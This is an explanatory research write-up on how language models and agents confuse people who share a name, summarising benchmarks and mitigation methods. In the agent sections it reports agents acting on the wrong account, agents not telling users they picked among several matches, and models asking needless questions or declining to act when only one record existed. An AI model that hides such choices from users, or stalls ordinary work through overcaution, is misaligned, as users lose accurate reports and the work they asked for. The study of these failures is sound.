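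If the model's training favours giving a complete answer over admitting that it doesn't know the date, it may give the only death date it has for that name. That would be a guess, but the date would still be the coach's, so the error would still be a misattribution.

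## Can a model notice that a name is shared, and what helps it keep people apart?

A model that notices a shared name can ask which person the user means, describe each person separately, or choose one and say which one it chose.

For Dick Hanley, describing both the swimmer and the coach works well, because each needs only a short paragraph and the user doesn't have to answer a question first. "Faculty of Law" can mean more than 300 different places, so it is quicker to ask which university the user means. For Michael Jordan, it is usually enough to describe the basketball player and tell the user that the answer is about him.

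The more harm a mistake would do, the surer the model should be before it chooses. If a mistake is 20 times as bad as a needless question, the model should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. A reader can often correct a wrong biography, but a mistake can do much more harm when an AI agent sends an email or cancels a booking.

### Recognizing an ambiguous name without mentioning it

Models often answer for the wrong meaning of a name even when they can describe each of its meanings. *To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 49 names, such as Apple, Amazon and Boeing, that can each mean a company or something else. The models could describe both meanings when asked about each. The researchers then asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as a founding year or a date of birth.

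The models chose the right meaning 80.0% of the time when the property in the question was the only clue, and 90.5% of the time when the question also included a word such as "company" or "person". When they chose wrong, they mostly chose the meaning they preferred in a separate task, which was usually the more popular one on Wikipedia. When asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", Mixtral replied that Boeing is a company.

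In one respect, this test is easier than telling two people apart, because a company has no date of birth. But "Boeing" alone is an odd way to refer to the company's founder. The models in this test are now old, and the 2026 models in the experiment with celebrity names did follow the description when it clearly referred to someone else.

Asking a model to check its own answer may not help. GPT-3.5 answered that Walt Disney was not born on December 5, 1901, then gave that same date as his birth date.

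*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared what models recognize with what they do, using 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. Some of the ambiguous questions involved shared names, such as "Who is Ben Stone?", and others left out a year or a country. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the ten models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones.

When the same models were asked to answer the questions, they typically did so more than 95% of the time. The Claude 3.5 models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding Wikipedia passages made all the models less likely to ask. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards models for answering, though they didn't test this. Their prompt also requested an answer, which may have discouraged the models from asking for clarification. The models they tested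 date from 2025 or earlier.

### What happens when a model can ask

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) gives models an explicit option to ask questions. Each of the test's 210 questions has a little-known answer that resembles something more popular. One describes a team sport in which players hit a fast projectile and opponents try to intercept it. This could be baseball, but the answer is the Swiss sport Hornussen.

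The question mentions only features the two share. GPT-4o plays the user, with access to the features that distinguish them, such as Hornussen's plastic puck, but can reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". In each of up to ten rounds, the tested model can search the web, send the user a question or give its final answer.

GPT-5 scored highest of the 17 models, at 13.73%. When the prompt included all the distinguishing features, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 71.50%. The table shows the percentage of the time these two models were right under each condition.

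| What the model could use | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 7.62 | 5.18 |
| Search | 9.52 | 8.81 |
| Questions to the user | 25.24 | 12.86 |
| Search and questions | 13.73 | 10.00 |
| All the distinguishing features | 67.88 | 71.50 |

Searching barely helped, because a model can't learn from a web page which sport the user has in mind. Both models did better when they could only ask questions than when they could also search, perhaps because they searched when they should have asked. In about 70% of GPT-5's failures, it had answered after asking few or no questions.

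On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 20% to 40% when the researchers forced it to ask more before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 8% to at most 18%, and GPT-4o-mini didn't improve at all. In the main test, GPT-4o-mini had asked questions in 74% of its rounds but was right only 7% of the time, so a model also has to ask the right questions.

These scores probably understate how well models handle shared names. The instructions barred models from asking the user to confirm a candidate's name and allowed only yes-or-no questions. A model therefore couldn't ask "the swimmer or the coach?", which would be enough to identify the right Dick Hanley. Deng and colleagues also rewrote questions that at least two of three strong models could answer without asking, so the low scores when models don't ask questions are partly a result of the design. The test also pairs similar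 things with different names rather than things that share a name.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* tested newer models on 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese. At 463 points in these questions, the researchers made the wording ambiguous or introduced a factual error. In 38% of these cases, several entities matched the same description. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro had the highest score at 43.1%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 40.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 39.8%. Gemini reached 81.0% on unambiguous questions. We can't compare these scores directly with InteractComp's because the questions differ and the simulated user gives fuller replies.

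The models detected factual errors more readily than ambiguous names. This is probably because search results contradict a factual error, while a page about the wrong person may not contradict anything in the request.

When models reached an ambiguous step, they got it right 93.4% of the time if they searched and then asked the simulated user, 56.5% if they guessed immediately, and 51.9% if they kept searching before they guessed. The models chose when to ask, so they may have asked mainly where the ambiguity was easy to spot. The simulated user also always had a useful clue, which a real user may not have.

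A reminder that the request might be ambiguous helped models notice the problem more than it helped them answer. Their average score for detecting ambiguity, which falls when they miss an ambiguous request or ask a needless question, rose from 45.3 to 64.9 out of 100. The share of questions they answered correctly rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell slightly. In AmbigDocs, examples of good answers reduced merging only for GPT-4.

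### When the search hides the second person

A model may also fail to ask which person the user means because its search results don't show that anyone else has the name. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* tests this with requests such as "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva." Two reservations match the name equally well, and the agent can't undo a cancellation. The researchers varied how much the search revealed about the second reservation and counted how often agents went ahead without asking.

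| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents, average | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96% to 100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93% to 100% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When the search reported a count of two, the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) always opened the second record and never cancelled anything. Most earlier agents didn't open it, even though many mentioned the count in their reasoning. More reasoning can change this. The open model gpt-oss-120b opened the second record in under 10% of runs at a low reasoning setting and in over 90% at a high one.

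When nothing revealed a second record, however, the newest models cancelled almost as often as when only one existed. The paper proves that no model can do better under these conditions. Suppose one database has a single Sophia Silva and another has two, but every search the agent can run returns the same results from both. The agent's first step depends only on the request, which is the same in both cases. Each later step depends on the request and the results so far, which are also the same. The agent must therefore be equally likely to act, rather than ask, in both cases.

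If searches of the two databases return slightly different results, the agent's behaviour can differ only slightly. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the probabilities that it acts before asking anything when there are one and two records. Then

$$|\alpha_1 - \alpha_2| \le \mathrm{TV}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two cases in the probability of any set of possible search histories. When the searches look identical, TV is zero.

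A more cautious prompt can't solve this, because it can only make the agent ask more often whether or not the name is shared. The same limit applies to a biography if the search returns only the coach's pages. A model that remembers the swimmer from training could still mention him, but it won't remember an ordinary customer or most obscure people. For them, the model needs a better search or an answer from the user.

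The researchers compared several better searches in a simulated shop. They added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks and ran 13 earlier agents with a simulated user who knew their own street address. The table gives percentages of conversations, averaged over both orders of the two customers in the database.

| What the customer search returned | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
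|---|---|---|---|
| The first match only | 12.9 | 46.0 | 38.4 |
| Every match | 4.2 | 30.1 | 54.9 |
| Every match, with the street address partly hidden | 0.9 | 7.6 | 64.5 |
| An account only after the user's street matched | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.5 |

With the street check, agents completed about as many tasks as when only one customer had the name (66.0%). The two zeros follow from the design as long as the user knows the address and gives it truthfully, but the researchers didn't test users who don't know it. When the address was partly hidden, agents asking the user to choose named the other customer's street in nearly two thirds of the conversations where this could happen. The table doesn't show this drawback.

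Real search tools can also hide matches. The researchers had a Gemini model examine the code of 418 tools. Of the non-benchmark tools that limit their results, about two in five don't indicate when there are more. But nearly all of those return at least ten records, so they would usually show both people when only two share a name.

### Separating people before writing

Checking for namesakes takes the least work before any documents have been collected. Kassis (2026), in *MIMEO*, describes a program that collects a named expert's public work into a file for AI agents. The program first runs one web search on the name and has a model decide whether several notable people share it. If they do, the user picks one. If no user is present, the program stops and explains how to specify the person.

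MIMEO's first check for shared names adds one search and one model call to a process that averages about 38 model calls. Checking early is worthwhile because later checks can miss the error. MIMEO compares quotations with the saved pages and rejected 13.2% of the quotations, but a real quotation from another person with the same name would pass. Kassis didn't measure how many shared names the first check catches, and a single search could easily miss an obscure person.

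Once the program knows who is meant, it can add an identifying detail to every query. Each search for Hanley would include "Olympic swimmer" as well as the name. Extra words more than doubled the accuracy of keyword search in the test with AI papers that share a name. But the added words have to appear in the documents, so a page that calls Hanley a "freestyle relay medallist" might rank too low.

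Yujia Hu and colleagues apply the same idea when they extract facts from GPT-5.1's memory. Each request includes the entity's stored description as well as its name. The program also uses these descriptions to sort new mentions. Suppose GPT-5.1 lists *Munich* among Mathieu Amalric's notable works:

1. The program finds the five existing entries whose names are most similar to "Munich".
2. GPT-5-mini reads the new statement and the descriptions of those entries. It chooses a match, rejects them all or marks the case as unsure.
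3. If it rejects them all, GPT-5.1 uses the statement to write a description of the new entity, in this case a film.
4. The program searches again, this time only among entries named exactly "Munich", and finds up to five with the most similar descriptions. GPT-5-mini compares them with the new description, and if none fits, the program creates a new entry.

The final comparison matters most for very common names. A list of five candidates can't include all 300 Faculties of Law, but comparing descriptions can move the one at the right university to the top.

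Hu and colleagues checked the results by hand. Of 100 mentions that the program had matched to an entry with the same name, 98 were matched correctly. All 100 pairs that it had kept apart despite a shared name were different entities. Without steps 3 and 4 as a second check, the program wrongly merged 5 of 100 new entities into existing ones. Building the whole knowledge base took 70 days and cost $6,992 in model fees, or less than half a cent for each of its 1.6 million entities.

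A similar method could sort search results before a model writes a biography. A program would extract the dates, places and occupations from each page and compare them with those of the people it had already found. It would add the page to a matching person's group, start a new group or set the page aside. The model would then write about each group separately.

No published test seems to measure how much this reduces merged biographies. The nearest evidence is that models found more of the right answers in AmbigDocs when they read each document separately, as in MADAM-RAG. The system would also have to keep every group, whereas Astute RAG chooses one. A sorting mistake could be hard to detect later. If the program puts a page about the coach in the swimmer's group, the wrong date of death will pass a check against that group.

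### The cost of being careful

Models that look for shared names will also ask needless clarifying questions. Most of the models that Su and Cardie tested were worse at recognizing clear questions than ambiguous ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are ambiguous, and a model asks about 70% of those and 40% of the clear ones. It would ask 70 useful clarifying questions and 360 needless ones, so about five in six would be needless.

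Agents have the same problem. In the flight reservation tests, the researchers added an instruction to ask whenever a description fitted more than one record. When the search reported two matches, this cut how often the earlier agents acted from 54% to 9%. But it also made most of them at least 20 percentage points less likely to act when only one record existed. The newest models rarely acted after a note that other reservations might match, even when no others matched.

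Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) found a similar trade-off in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*. They gave agents tasks such as "email Alex about the launch", where several people or documents could match. Agents that acted directly always chose the right tool, such as email, but used it on the wrong person or record in 24% to 26% of runs.

The researchers then added a check before each action. It lists the people and records that the action needs, finds possible matches, and lets the agent proceed only if the evidence clearly favours one. Otherwise, the agent has to ask or wait. This reduced wrong choices to zero on the 60 test tasks, but agents completed fewer tasks because they stopped more often. The check can compare only the candidates that a search returns, so it wouldn't catch a Sophia Silva who was missing from the results.

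An agent can avoid interrupting the user by choosing one person and saying so, but agents often don't mention the choice. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, the researchers gave 13 earlier agents a way to undo their actions. Twelve acted after the search had reported a second record, and 11 of the 12 told the user about that record in at most half of those cases.

Asking the user also fails when the answer doesn't distinguish the people. In two thirds of the shop tasks, the original instructions gave the simulated customer only a name and a zip code, which both customers shared. Two of the newest models made 14 changes to the wrong account after questioning whether it was the right one. Ten of these changes followed an answer that couldn't identify the right customer, and none followed an answer that could.

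Obscure people are the hardest to keep apart, because there may be no other detail to ask for or search with. More than half of the entities in Hu and colleagues' knowledge base occur only once, so a description may depend on a single statement. The entity may also not exist, since human checkers found no evidence for 4.6% of the entities missing from Wikidata, compared with 2.0% of all entities. A description can therefore distinguish a real person from an invented one without showing which is real.

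When the evidence doesn't show who a page is about, a careful system has to leave the page out. A report about "Dick Hanley, the American sportsman" fits both the swimmer and the coach, so any other information in it is lost. Deleting doubtful claims after writing, as the *Phantom Merge* correction method does, also loses information. For a famous person, other sources can usually fill the gap. For someone who appears in only two or three documents, leaving one out could remove most of what is known about them.
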